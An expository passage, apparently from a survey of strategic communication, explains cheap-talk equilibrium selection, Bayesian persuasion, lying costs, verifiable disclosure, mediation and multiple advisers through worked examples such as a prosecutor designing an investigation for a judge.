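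A sender who always wants a higher action than the receiver does may still want to make the state look lower. This happens when the lowest message also covers many much higher states, which raise the receiver's action above what even a biased sender in a low state wants.

Chen and colleagues prove that under condition (M), only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies NITS. Without that condition, every equilibrium with the maximum number of intervals still satisfies NITS, but others may too.

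One argument for giving the lowest sender a veto starts by letting senders prove that their state is no higher than it really is. This breaks every equilibrium that fails NITS and leaves the others intact, even though it looks harmless because no sender would want to pass for the one in the lowest state. Chen and colleagues give the example of a committee that wants to seem to have deliberated for a long time. It can't prove that it spent the whole session deliberating, but announcing its decision proves that it had finished by then.

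Chen and colleagues also consider two small departures from pure cheap talk. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message at face value. In the other, lying has a small cost. As these chances or costs shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy NITS. Both results cover only equilibria in which higher states lead to higher messages. With lying costs, higher messages must also lead to higher actions. For the first version, they note that any cheap-talk equilibrium can emerge in the limit without such a restriction, if there are finitely many states, messages and actions.

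### Adjusting towards three messages

Another way to choose an equilibrium is to let the parties adjust to each other and see where they end up. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, assume that messages have an order that both parties know, such as "low", "middle" and "high". In their model, the sender never uses a lower message in a higher state, and the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action.

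This order prevents babbling from sustaining itself. Suppose every adviser says "middle". Under the order, the client would still take "low" to mean the very lowest state and "high" to mean the very highest, so the client would set a budget of 0 after "low", 100 after "middle" and 200 after "high". Advisers below 40 would then switch to "low", and those above 140 would switch to "high". As the client adjusts the budgets, the boundaries move to 45 and 120, then to about 43 and 111, and eventually to 27 and 93, the boundaries in the three-message equilibrium.

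Gordon and colleagues prove that the process converges to the equilibrium with the most intervals from any starting point, if there are enough messages and only one equilibrium satisfies NITS. Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, can select the same equilibrium. When there are more messages than intervals, biased advisers end up using only the highest ones, such as superlatives.

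They describe the shared order as a critical assumption, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are two states, two messages and two actions, and the two parties have identical interests. With no order on the messages, deleting dominated strategies removes nothing, so an equilibrium in which both choose their codes at random survives. Once the order rules out saying "low" for high and "high" for low, only the informative outcome is left. The assumption is reasonable for people who speak the same language, but it means the argument starts with part of the coordination problem already solved.

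### Reasons not to presume the maximum

Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, compares whole equilibria. One equilibrium is more persuasive than another if it contains a message that all its intended senders would end up wanting to send. Some of them prefer the new equilibrium from the start, and the rest must come to prefer it once the first group has left the old one and changed the receiver's view of whoever remains. This criterion avoids the flaw in Farrell's test and keeps the babbling equilibrium in the two-type game above. It also works for costly signals, and selects a single outcome for the sender in a standard class of models that includes Spence's. However, Zeng acknowledges that it can't single out the equilibrium with the most intervals in the Crawford–Sobel model. NITS can, but it requires a lowest type, and Zeng sees no clear way to define one in games like Farrell's. Zeng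 leaves open whether any criterion can select a unique outcome in both Spence's model and Crawford and Sobel's.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) develops a criterion for selecting equilibria, in Farrell's tradition, that also covers senders who may have evidence. When there is only cheap talk, it gives a unique prediction for the sender's payoff. If the same two parties play repeatedly, they can reach outcomes that are not possible when they play only once. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies this case with quadratic payoffs and finds that when the parties can renegotiate as they go, the receiver gets the larger share of the gains from truth-telling. The receiver's action is then a compromise closer to the receiver's ideal than to the sender's.

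Laboratory evidence for a general rule about which equilibrium people play is mixed at best, but Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof.

The case for expecting the equilibrium with the most intervals also depends on the direction of the bias. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, applies the adjustment test to senders who want more than the receiver in low states and less in high ones. If such a game is symmetric around the middle, the stable equilibrium always has one interval fewer than the maximum.

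An adviser who dislikes extremes might want a budget of 60 plus 0.4 times what the project deserves. An equilibrium can then have at most two messages, with the boundary at 100 and budgets of 50 and 150. If the client instead thinks the boundary is at 110 and spends 55 or 155, the adviser is indifferent between those budgets when the project deserves 112.5. When the client adjusts to that, the boundary moves to about 116, and it keeps moving until the adviser never says "high". The stable equilibrium is therefore babbling. The client and adviser also disagree in advance about which equilibrium is better. The client would do better with two messages, but the adviser's expected loss is about 0.026 with two messages and 0.013 with babbling.

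## When the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance

Before learning the state, an adviser with a bias of 1/20 would rather be honest and believed than vague. Suppose the adviser chooses a reporting rule at that point, announces it to the client, and must then follow it. A reporting rule sets the probability of each message in each state, so it can be honest, coarse, random or uninformative.

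Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out which rule the sender would pick, and the game with full commitment is now called Bayesian persuasion, after the title of their paper. Engineers call it a Stackelberg game because one side, the leader, announces its strategy and the other replies. In Nash play, which includes cheap talk, neither side commits first.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both know the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

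The prosecutor can't persuade the judge through cheap talk. The prosecutor would always send whichever message gave the best chance of conviction, so the judge learns nothing and always acquits. For the same reason, Sally couldn't talk Rayco into giving her the demanding job when she wanted it regardless of her ability.

Now suppose the prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. A judge who hears "guilty" is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting and, by assumption,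 convicts. The assumption matters little, because the judge would strictly prefer to convict if the group included 29 innocent people instead of 30. The conviction rate is 60%, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The judge gains nothing from the reports. All 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions are correct, so the judge gets 70 verdicts out of 100 right, the same number as by acquitting everyone.

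### Drawing the concave envelope

The best investigation leaves the judge with a belief of 0 with probability 0.4 and a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Bayes' rule always makes the posteriors average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it imposes no other restriction. If the sender wants message m to occur with probability τ_m and to leave the receiver with the belief μ_m, the following rule achieves it, as long as the beliefs average to the prior:

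P(m | θ) = μ_m(θ) · τ_m / P(θ).

The probability of a "guilty" finding is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent.

The sender can therefore choose the posteriors directly and work out the messages afterwards. With two states, a belief is a single number μ, and a graph is enough to find the best choice.

1. For each belief μ, plot the sender's expected payoff v(μ) when the receiver holds that belief and takes the best action for it. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards.
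2. Choose one belief on each side of the prior and join the two points on the graph with a straight line. A rule that leads to these two beliefs gives the sender the height of the line at the prior.
3. Find the highest such line. For the prosecutor it runs from a payoff of 0 at μ = 0 to a payoff of 1 at μ = 0.5, so its height is 2μ, or 0.6 at the prior.
4. Repeat this for every possible prior. The heights form the concave envelope of v, the smallest concave function lying on or above it. Here it equals 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 from there on.

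Aumann and Maschler had already used this construction for their repeated games. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope is above v at the prior. If v is concave, a best rule for the sender is to reveal nothing, and if v is strictly convex, the best rule is to reveal everything.

### A committed adviser reveals everything

For the adviser and the client, the formula L_S = L_R + b² from the previous section holds for every reporting rule, including random ones, because its derivation requires only that the client's action be the average state given the message. The adviser can't change b², so the adviser's best rule is the one that minimizes the client's error, which is full revelation.

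With b = 1/20, commitment lowers the adviser's expected loss from 0.0184 to 0.0025 and the client's from 0.0159 to 0. The same rule, full disclosure, is best for any constant bias, even one above 1/4, where cheap talk conveys nothing. Bias therefore makes the adviser vague only when the adviser cannot promise not to exaggerate.

With other kinds of disagreement, even a committed sender may do best to reveal nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician wants the policy to equal θ, while a lobbyist wants αθ + (1 − α)θ*, where θ* is a fixed policy more extreme than any the politician would want. The lobbyist's best rule is full revelation if α is above 1/2 and silence if it is below. The lobbyist's expected loss equals (1 − 2α)·E[a²], where a is the policy the politician chooses, plus terms that the reporting rule can't change. The value of θ* affects only those other terms,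 so it doesn't change the best rule. More information makes the politician's choices vary more, which raises E[a²]. This reduces the lobbyist's loss if α is above 1/2 and increases it if α is below.

One adviser in the previous section wanted a budget of 60 plus 0.4 times what the project deserves, with budgets running from 0 to 200. On the scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.3 + 0.4θ, so α = 0.4. This adviser would commit to saying nothing, because the expected loss is then 0.013, compared with 0.030 under full revelation.

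Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the lobbyist in their model commissions either a fully revealing study or none, whereas real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. To explain the difference, they suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in the model.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

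The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Many other senders, such as salespeople on commission, also have preferences that don't depend on the state. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) determine how much such a sender can gain from cheap talk, and how much more from commitment.

In their simplest example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for the status quo. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, and at exactly 3/4 is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo.

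If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. It can still be partly credible by making that recommendation less reliable. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right with probability 3/4, and the lawmaker, who is indifferent, passes the reform half the time. Both recommendations give the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it has no reason to depart from this rule. Sobel's result that a sender with the same ranking in every state can't influence the receiver doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the receiver never randomises.

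With commitment, the think tank would use the same rule, but the lawmaker could pass reform 2 every time the think tank recommended it. The lawmaker would lose nothing by doing so, and the think tank would get 5/3 on average. Under cheap talk, the lawmaker has to turn down half of these recommendations to keep the think tank from making too many.

| Sender's average payoff | No information | Cheap talk | Full revelation | Best committed rule |
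|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Think tank | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

Lipnowski and Ravid's general method uses the worst message in a reporting rule. If every message gives the sender at least s, and s is at least the payoff from silence, then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender exactly s. If a message is worth more than s, the sender makes it less informative until it is worth only s.

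A function is quasiconcave if, between any two points, it never falls below the lower of its values at those points. With two states, the graph of such a function has no valleys. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the most a sender of this kind can get from cheap talk is the quasiconcave envelope of v, the smallest quasiconcave function on or above v (given a technical condition at jumps). The sender can fill in valleys only with flat lines, because all the messages in use must give the sender the same payoff. The vertical distance between the concave and quasiconcave envelopes at the prior is the value of commitment.

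Let μ be the probability that reform 2 is the good one. For the think tank, v is 1 up to μ = 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards. Cheap talk raises the payoff in the middle range to 1. The concave envelope is 1 + 4μ/3 up to μ = 3/4, so commitment adds a further 2/3 at μ = 1/2. The prosecutor's v has no such dip, so cheap talk adds nothing and commitment adds the full 0.6. Lipnowski and Ravid also prove that with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, a sender of this kind either gets the best possible payoff from cheap talk or would strictly gain from commitment.

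The gain from commitment can be small. In another of their examples, a broker knows an investor's ideal holding and earns a fee on every unit the investor trades. In the broker's best cheap-talk equilibrium, the broker says only whether the ideal is above or below the median. If the ideal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the investor starts at 1/2 and the fee is 1/8 per unit, the broker earns 0.0156 on average. With commitment, the broker would reveal the exact ideal and earn 0.0176 on average. Without commitment, the investor wouldn't believe an exact figure, because the broker would always name an extreme one to generate more trade.

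*A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) extends the geometric approach to costly signals and to senders whose payoffs depend on the state.

### When the best rule is random

Unlike the committed adviser's rule, the prosecutor's rule involves chance, because an innocent defendant can get either finding. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, work out when a committed sender needs to randomise. They mainly study a receiver who guesses the state and gets 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

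With two states, the answer comes from comparing three rules. Let π be the probability of the less likely state.

- **Full revelation:** The receiver always guesses correctly.
- **Silence:** The receiver always guesses the likelier state, and so is wrong with probability π, always when the less likely state is true.
- **Randomising:** The sender uses one message for all of the less likely state and an equal amount of the likelier one. The receiver, who is then indifferent, guesses the less likely state, and so is wrong with probability π, always when the likelier state is true.

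The best rule therefore depends on which of the receiver's mistakes the sender wants. If the sender doesn't want a wrong guess in either state, full revelation is best. Otherwise the sender chooses between silence and randomising by comparing how much they gain or lose from a mistake in each state. The prosecutor randomises because they gain when innocent defendants, the larger group, are convicted and lose when guilty ones are acquitted.

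A rule that is coarse but not random needs at least three states. Suppose a client has to guess which of three departments caused a fault, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The adviser wants the client to guess correctly, but to blame the first department when the second is at fault. The adviser can report either "first or second" or "third". The client blames the first department after hearing "first or second", so the adviser gets the preferred guess in every state.

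Kazıklı and colleagues show that with more states, the sender needs to consider only posteriors that put all probability on one state or split it equally among several, of which there are seven when there are three states. They also prove that if the sender's expected payoff varies continuously with the receiver's belief, the best rule is to reveal either everything or nothing. Continuity is very restrictive because it makes the game equivalent to one in which the two parties' interests are either identical or completely opposed.

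Kazıklı and colleagues describe randomised rules as misinformation and coarse rules as truthfully hiding information. "Misinformation" would fit better if the judge took every finding at face value. The judge in the model knows the rule and is right just as often as without it.

According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), for almost all preferences in games with finitely many states and actions, a sender gains from commitment exactly when the sender gains from being able to randomise. To see why a sender who gains nothing from randomising gains nothing from commitment, suppose the best committed rule isn't random and the receiver strictly prefers the action that follows each message. If the sender wanted to send a different message in some state, the sender could have committed to doing so with a small probability, and the receiver would have acted as before. That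 would have been better than the best rule, which is impossible. So the sender never wants to deviate, and the rule is already an equilibrium without commitment. The argument doesn't apply to the adviser and the client, because the client changes the budget in response to even the slightest exaggeration. In their case, commitment is valuable even though the best rule is to report honestly.

Randomising can also lead to an inefficient outcome, meaning that some other outcome would make one party better off and neither worse off. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) find that in finite two-player games, an outcome that randomises in more than one state is almost always inefficient. The persuasion outcome is always efficient when there are only two actions, as in the prosecutor's case, but often isn't when there are more.

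### Where commitment could come from

Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give several settings where they think it is reasonable to assume that the sender chooses a rule before learning the facts. Sometimes the law imposes commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors willingly disclose the rest. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do. Researchers have to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major medical journal to consider the results.

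The sender doesn't have to report everything. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which findings to disclose, provided the sender can't fake them.

However, the institutions that enforce a rule may be imperfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and has some chance of influencing what it says. The paper shows that a small increase in this chance can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff, and that an increase can also benefit the receiver.

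The prosecutor example shows how the drop happens. Suppose the prosecutor can rewrite the finding with probability x, and always writes "guilty" when able to. If x is at most 3/7, the prosecutor can offset this with a stricter investigation, so that 3/7 of innocent defendants are still reported as guilty and the conviction rate stays at 60%. Once x exceeds 3/7, even a perfect investigation leaves more innocent than guilty people among those reported as guilty. The judge then stops convicting, and the prosecutor's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.

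*Essays on Strategic Communication* (Habu, 2023) shows that a receiver can do worse by finding out as much as possible about whether the sender is reliable, because such checks also affect how much information the sender chooses to provide. In Habu's model, the receiver's best investigation always leaves some doubt about the sender. The receiver must either commit to leaving that doubt unresolved or hand the investigation to a third party with somewhat different interests.

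Reputation is another possible source of commitment, but it works less well for random rules. If the prosecutor reports an innocent person as guilty, the prosecutor may be lying or may be following the rule. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* considers a patient sender who advises a series of receivers, each of whom sees the record of past messages and outcomes. As Lipnowski and Ravid summarise the result, the sender can credibly use only rules that assign each state to a single message, unless a well-designed mediator helps.

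### Counting messages

*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that a receiver can restore some commitment just by counting messages. The sender observes a new state and sends a message in each period, but never learns what the receiver did. The two sides therefore can't sustain cooperation in the usual way, by rewarding or punishing each other for past behaviour.

Suppose the think tank and the lawmaker face a new pair of reforms in each period. Under the best rule it could commit to, the think tank recommends reform 2 two-thirds of the time. The lawmaker therefore divides time into blocks of, say, 300 periods, and allows 200 recommendations of reform 2 and 100 of reform 1 in each block. Once the think tank has used up its quota for one reform, the lawmaker treats any further recommendation of that reform as a recommendation of the other.

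Whatever the think tank says, the lawmaker now passes reform 2 exactly 200 times and reform 1 exactly 100 times, so the think tank gets the full 5/3 on average. Because the think tank cares only about these totals, it neither gains nor loses by departing from the rule. The result therefore depends on the think tank following the rule when it is indifferent.

If the sender's payoff depends on the state, counting usually restores only part of the commitment, because the sender can still swap messages between states without changing their totals. But an adviser with a constant bias has no reason to swap. In the version with equally likely budgets of 0, 25, 50 and 75 and a bias of 20, the adviser exaggerates in a single period. With a quota of one quarter for each figure, an adviser who reports a 25 as a 50 must report some other project below its true figure. If the adviser swaps a 25 and a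 50, the two budgets miss the adviser's targets by 5 and 45, compared with 20 each under honest reporting. With squared losses the swap is much worse for the adviser, who therefore reports honestly under the quotas.

Jain shows that when the states in different periods are independent, the parties can reach exactly the payoffs that quotas allow, along with averages of those payoffs. When states persist, the receiver can also check pairs of successive messages. In one of Jain's examples, this gives the receiver an average payoff of 7/3, whereas quotas on single messages allow at most 2.

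Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study almost the same situation, with independent states and no feedback, and reach the opposite conclusion for senders like the think tank. They show that the repeated game is equivalent to a single round of cheap talk in which the sender can also burn a limited amount of money. According to Jain, their result implies that repetition doesn't help a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, however patient the two parties are.

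The difference comes from what counts as an equilibrium. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires the receiver to take the best action after every message. Suppose the think tank has followed its rule and, by chance, has to recommend reform 2 for the 201st time in a block. This recommendation is as reliable as the previous 200, and the think tank will never know what the lawmaker did, so the lawmaker has no reason to treat it differently. But if the lawmaker always reasons this way, they aren't enforcing a quota, and the think tank can recommend reform 2 as often as it likes.

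Jain instead uses uniform equilibrium, which requires only that sufficiently patient players can't gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. In long blocks, the quotas bind in only a small share of periods, so enforcing them reduces the lawmaker's average payoff very little. But the lawmaker still has to follow a rule that is sometimes slightly against their own interest. Jain's result therefore replaces the sender's commitment with a much smaller one by the receiver. Such a commitment is plausible for an organisation with fixed procedures, such as a university that caps the share of top marks each examiner can award, but less plausible for a client who judges each report as it comes in.

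## Lying costs, proof, mediators, second opinions and delegation

In the classic game, the adviser can name any figure without penalty, and the client can't check it. The client hears the figure exactly as sent, hears from nobody else, and then sets the budget alone. Changing any of these assumptions changes how much the client can gain from the adviser's knowledge. The benchmark at a bias of 1/20 is the client's expected loss in the three-message equilibrium, 0.0159.

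### When the sender can prove a claim

Suppose the adviser has documents that prove what the project deserves, and can withhold them but can't forge them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that in settings like this the receiver ends up learning everything, by an argument economists call unravelling.

If the client spends 100 whenever the adviser shows nothing, an adviser whose project deserves 150 will show the documents, because they want 160 and would rather get 150 than 100. An adviser whose project deserves 50 wants 60, so they would also rather show the documents and get 50. Only advisers whose projects deserve between 80 and 100 prefer to stay silent. Those projects deserve 90 on average, so the client should spend 90 after silence. But then only advisers whose projects deserve between 70 and 90 stay silent, and the client should spend 80. This continues until the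 client spends nothing after silence. No higher figure can last, because the projects of the advisers who prefer silence would deserve less, on average, than the client spends on them.

Vague but true claims don't help the adviser either. If the adviser proves only that the project deserves "at least 60", the client can assume the worst and spend 60. The client's loss is then zero, as it is when the adviser can commit to a reporting rule. The adviser also does better than with cheap talk.

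Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that unravelling requires each sender to be able to prove their state. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails if the sender may have no evidence. For example, an adviser who always wants the largest possible budget has no documents with probability q. If the adviser shows none, the client can't tell whether they are missing or hidden.

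Let s be the client's action after silence, on the scale from 0 to 1. Advisers with documents show them only if the state is above s. Silence therefore comes from advisers without documents, whose projects average 1/2, and from advisers hiding documents, whose projects average s/2. The client's best action is the average over both groups:

s = [q · 1/2 + (1 − q)s · s/2] / [q + (1 − q)s], which gives s = √q/(1 + √q).

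If a quarter of advisers have no documents, s is 1/3, or 67 on the budget scale, and every adviser whose documents show less than 67 hides them. The client's expected loss is 0.037, of which 0.021 would remain even if nobody hid anything, because some advisers have nothing to show. Even if only one adviser in a hundred lacks documents, an adviser who stays silent still gets a budget of 18.

### When lying is possible but costly

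Between cheap talk and proof lies the case where the sender can lie but pays for it. Kartik mentions random audits with penalties, the time a manager spends cooking the numbers, and plain dislike of lying. A report m now has a literal meaning, "the state is m", and in Kartik's main example the sender's payoff is

−(a − θ − b)² − k(m − θ)²,

where k measures how costly lies are. With k = 0 this is cheap talk.

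Suppose the sender reports ρ(θ) in state θ and the receiver works backwards from the report to the state. A sender who imitates a slightly higher state gains from the higher action at the rate 2b, and pays for the bigger lie at the rate 2k(ρ − θ)ρ′. In equilibrium the two have to balance, so

ρ′(θ) = b / (k(ρ(θ) − θ)).

Reports therefore have to lie above the truth. If they were honest, a tiny lie would cost almost nothing and would still raise the action. With an honest report in state 0, the solution is

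ρ − θ = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kρ/b)),

so the exaggeration grows with the state and levels off at b/k.

When b = 1/20 and k = 1/4, an adviser whose project deserves 60 claims 96. The client knows how much advisers exaggerate, so they aren't fooled and spend 60. The adviser still can't stop exaggerating, because the client would take a claim of 60 to mean that the project deserved only 29.

The highest possible claim is 200, so advisers whose projects deserve more than about 160 all claim 200, and the client spends 180 on each of them. Low states therefore separate and high states pool, the opposite of what happens when only the best senders can stand out. Kartik proves that some pooling remains however high lying costs are, as long as senders in higher states never make lower claims.

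The client's expected loss is about 0.0007, a small fraction of the loss under cheap talk. The adviser is also better off, with an expected loss of about 0.010, including the cost of lying, compared with 0.0184 under cheap talk. When lying costs are lower, the pool at the top covers more states and can split into several groups, which make the same top claim in different words. If k is small enough, the adviser never reveals the exact state and the cheap-talk intervals return. When the bias b is 1/4 or more, cheap talk is worthless, but with lying costs the adviser reveals something whenever k is greater than b − 1/4.

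Kartik's lying cost depends on the gap between the sender's report and the facts. A court or regulator might care instead about the gap between the facts and what the receiver believes. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, include both. In their model the language is imperfect, so even an honest report contains some noise. A graduate's true grades, for example, may overstate their ability. The sender wants the receiver to form a high estimate of the state, but bears a lying cost, with weight c, for departing from the literally correct report and a deception cost, with weight e, for leaving the receiver with an estimate that differs from the sender's own.

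The two penalties have opposite effects. A higher lying cost reduces exaggeration, but it also keeps the sender closer to the literally correct words, including their noise. A higher deception cost encourages the sender to correct for the noise, so the receiver learns more, but average exaggeration increases. The table applies the equilibrium formulas to a sender who knows the state exactly, when the state and the noise each have a variance of 1.

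| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 |

With some deception cost, the receiver learns almost everything as the lying cost approaches zero. However, the exaggeration and the sender's costs grow without limit, and Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that a real sender would refuse to report at all. They recommend high deception costs with some tolerance for literal untruths. Reports in their model have no upper bound, so their senders, unlike Kartik's advisers, can always make a higher claim.

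### Why a garbled message can help

A message that sometimes gets lost can be better than one that always arrives, as Roger Myerson showed with an example about a carrier pigeon. States A and B are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| State | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, the sender can't credibly reveal the state. A receiver who trusted an honest report of B would choose Z, which gives the sender 0, so the sender would claim A instead and get 1. The receiver therefore learns nothing and chooses Y, which gives the sender an average payoff of 1 and the receiver an average of 2.

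Now suppose the sender releases a pigeon only in state A, and half of all pigeons get lost. If one arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If none arrives, the state is probably B, but there is a one-in-three chance that it is A and the pigeon got lost, which is just enough to make the receiver willing to choose Y instead of Z. In state B the sender now gets 2 by staying silent and has no reason to lie. Average payoffs rise to 1.5 and 2.25.

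In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) apply the same idea to the game with quadratic payoffs and a uniform state. With some probability, a random message replaces the sender's, and the receiver can't tell whether this has happened. They show that a small amount of this noise can help both parties at almost every bias.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, calculate the limit of such improvements. A neutral mediator hears the sender's report in private and recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. In the uniform-quadratic case, with a bias b of at most 1/2, they prove that no mediator can reduce the receiver's expected loss below b(1 − b)/3.

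The bound follows from a short calculation. Write y(θ) for the average action in state θ and U(θ) for the sender's expected payoff there.

1. No sender may gain by imitating a neighbouring state, so U has to change with the state at the rate 2(y(θ) − θ − b). The sender's average payoff over all states is then U(0) + 2∫(1 − θ)(y(θ) − θ − b)dθ.
2. The receiver's action is always the average state given the recommendation. The average action is therefore 1/2, and the average of θ · y(θ) is 1/3 − L_R.
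3. Substituting these into the first step gives the sender an average payoff of U(0) + 2L_R − b.
4. That payoff also equals −L_R − b², because L_S = L_R + b² whenever the receiver is free to choose. Setting the two equal gives L_R = (b(1 − b) − U(0))/3.

Since U(0) can't be positive, the loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, and it reaches this bound only if the sender in state 0 gets exactly the action they want. In the three-message equilibrium, that sender wants a budget of 10 and gets 13, which is close enough that the best mediator reduces the client's loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158.

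Goltsman and colleagues also give a rule that reaches the bound. For b = 1/20, the mediator normally recommends 10 for projects that deserve less than 3, 16 for those between 3 and 29, 61 for those between 29 and 94, and 147 for the rest. In about one case in 740, the mediator recommends 10 whatever the adviser reported. Without these errors, a client who heard "10" would know that the project deserved less than 3 and would spend about 1.4. With them, the recommendation occasionally comes from a much better project, so projects that receive it deserve exactly 10 on average. The errors therefore make four messages possible, one more than cheap talk allows. A mediator who only passed on or censored reports would add nothing, because the adviser could do that alone.

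Mediation helps more at other biases. It lowers the loss from 0.0608 to 0.0533 at b = 0.2, and from 0.0833 to 0.07 at b = 0.3, where cheap talk conveys nothing. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) shows that for biases between 0 and 1/2, the best partition matches the best mediator only at biases of the form 1/(2j²), which are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. Our bias of 1/20 is close to 1/18.

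With other payoffs, a mediator who serves the sender may leave the receiver less informed than cheap talk would. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) gives an example with two states and three actions in which the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium fully reveals the state, while the sender's best mediation reveals less.

### A second round of conversation

A mediator is not always necessary. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found that two rounds of ordinary talk can do better than one if the receiver also talks. The receiver knows nothing the sender doesn't, but can help create randomness.

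For b = 1/20, the adviser first says whether the project deserves more or less than 80. At the same moment, each party names a number from 1 to 8. They add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 8. As long as either party picks at random, all eight remainders are equally likely, so neither can rig the result.

If the project deserves less than 80, the adviser then says whether it deserves more than 20, and the client spends 50 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. If the project deserves more than 80, the next step depends on the remainder. For five of the eight remainders, the conversation ends and the client spends 140. For the other three, the adviser also says whether the project deserves more than 120, and the client spends 160 if it does and 100 if it doesn't.

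An adviser whose project deserves 80 wants 90. Saying "less" leads to 50, a squared error of 1,600. Saying "more" leads to 140 with probability 5/8 and to 100 with probability 3/8, for an expected squared error of 1,600 again. The risk of ending up with 140 keeps advisers whose projects deserve slightly less than 80 from exaggerating. The client's expected loss is 0.0158, the same as with the best mediator.

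Goltsman and colleagues prove that for biases below 1/2, a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator if and only if the bias b is at most 1/8. To match the mediator, senders in states from 0 to 2b must get the action b, the average of those states, for certain. A sender just below 2b wants an action of almost 3b, and can guarantee one between 2b and (1 + 2b)/2 by posing as a sender from above 2b. If b is greater than 1/8, the sender prefers any action in that range to b and so will pose as one from above 2b, which prevents the conversation from matching the mediator. Goltsman and colleagues couldn't determine the best conversation for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, or rule out that one with no fixed limit on rounds might match the mediator there.

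*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares mediators with conversations of any length in games with finitely many states and actions. If the receiver has only two actions, a mediator can't raise the best payoff either party could get by talking. With three actions, a mediator can sometimes make both parties better off.

### A second adviser

Clients who distrust one adviser often ask another. In 2002 Marco Battaglini showed that if the decision has two dimensions, two biased advisers can together reveal everything, however large their biases.

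Suppose the client has to fund projects A and B. Adviser 1 wants 10 more than the client does for each project. Adviser 2 wants 10 more for A but agrees with the client about B. The client asks adviser 2 for the total and adviser 1 for A's part of it, and gives the rest to B.

Suppose A deserves 60 and B deserves 40. Adviser 1 would like 70 and 50 but can't change the total of 100. The closest split within that total is 60 and 40, so they tell the truth. Adviser 2 would like 70 for A but can't change A's budget. Adding to the total would only give more to B, and they already agree with the client about B's budget, so they also tell the truth. In general, the client finds, for each adviser, a direction at right angles to that adviser's bias, along which the two agree, and lets the adviser decide only how far to go in that direction.

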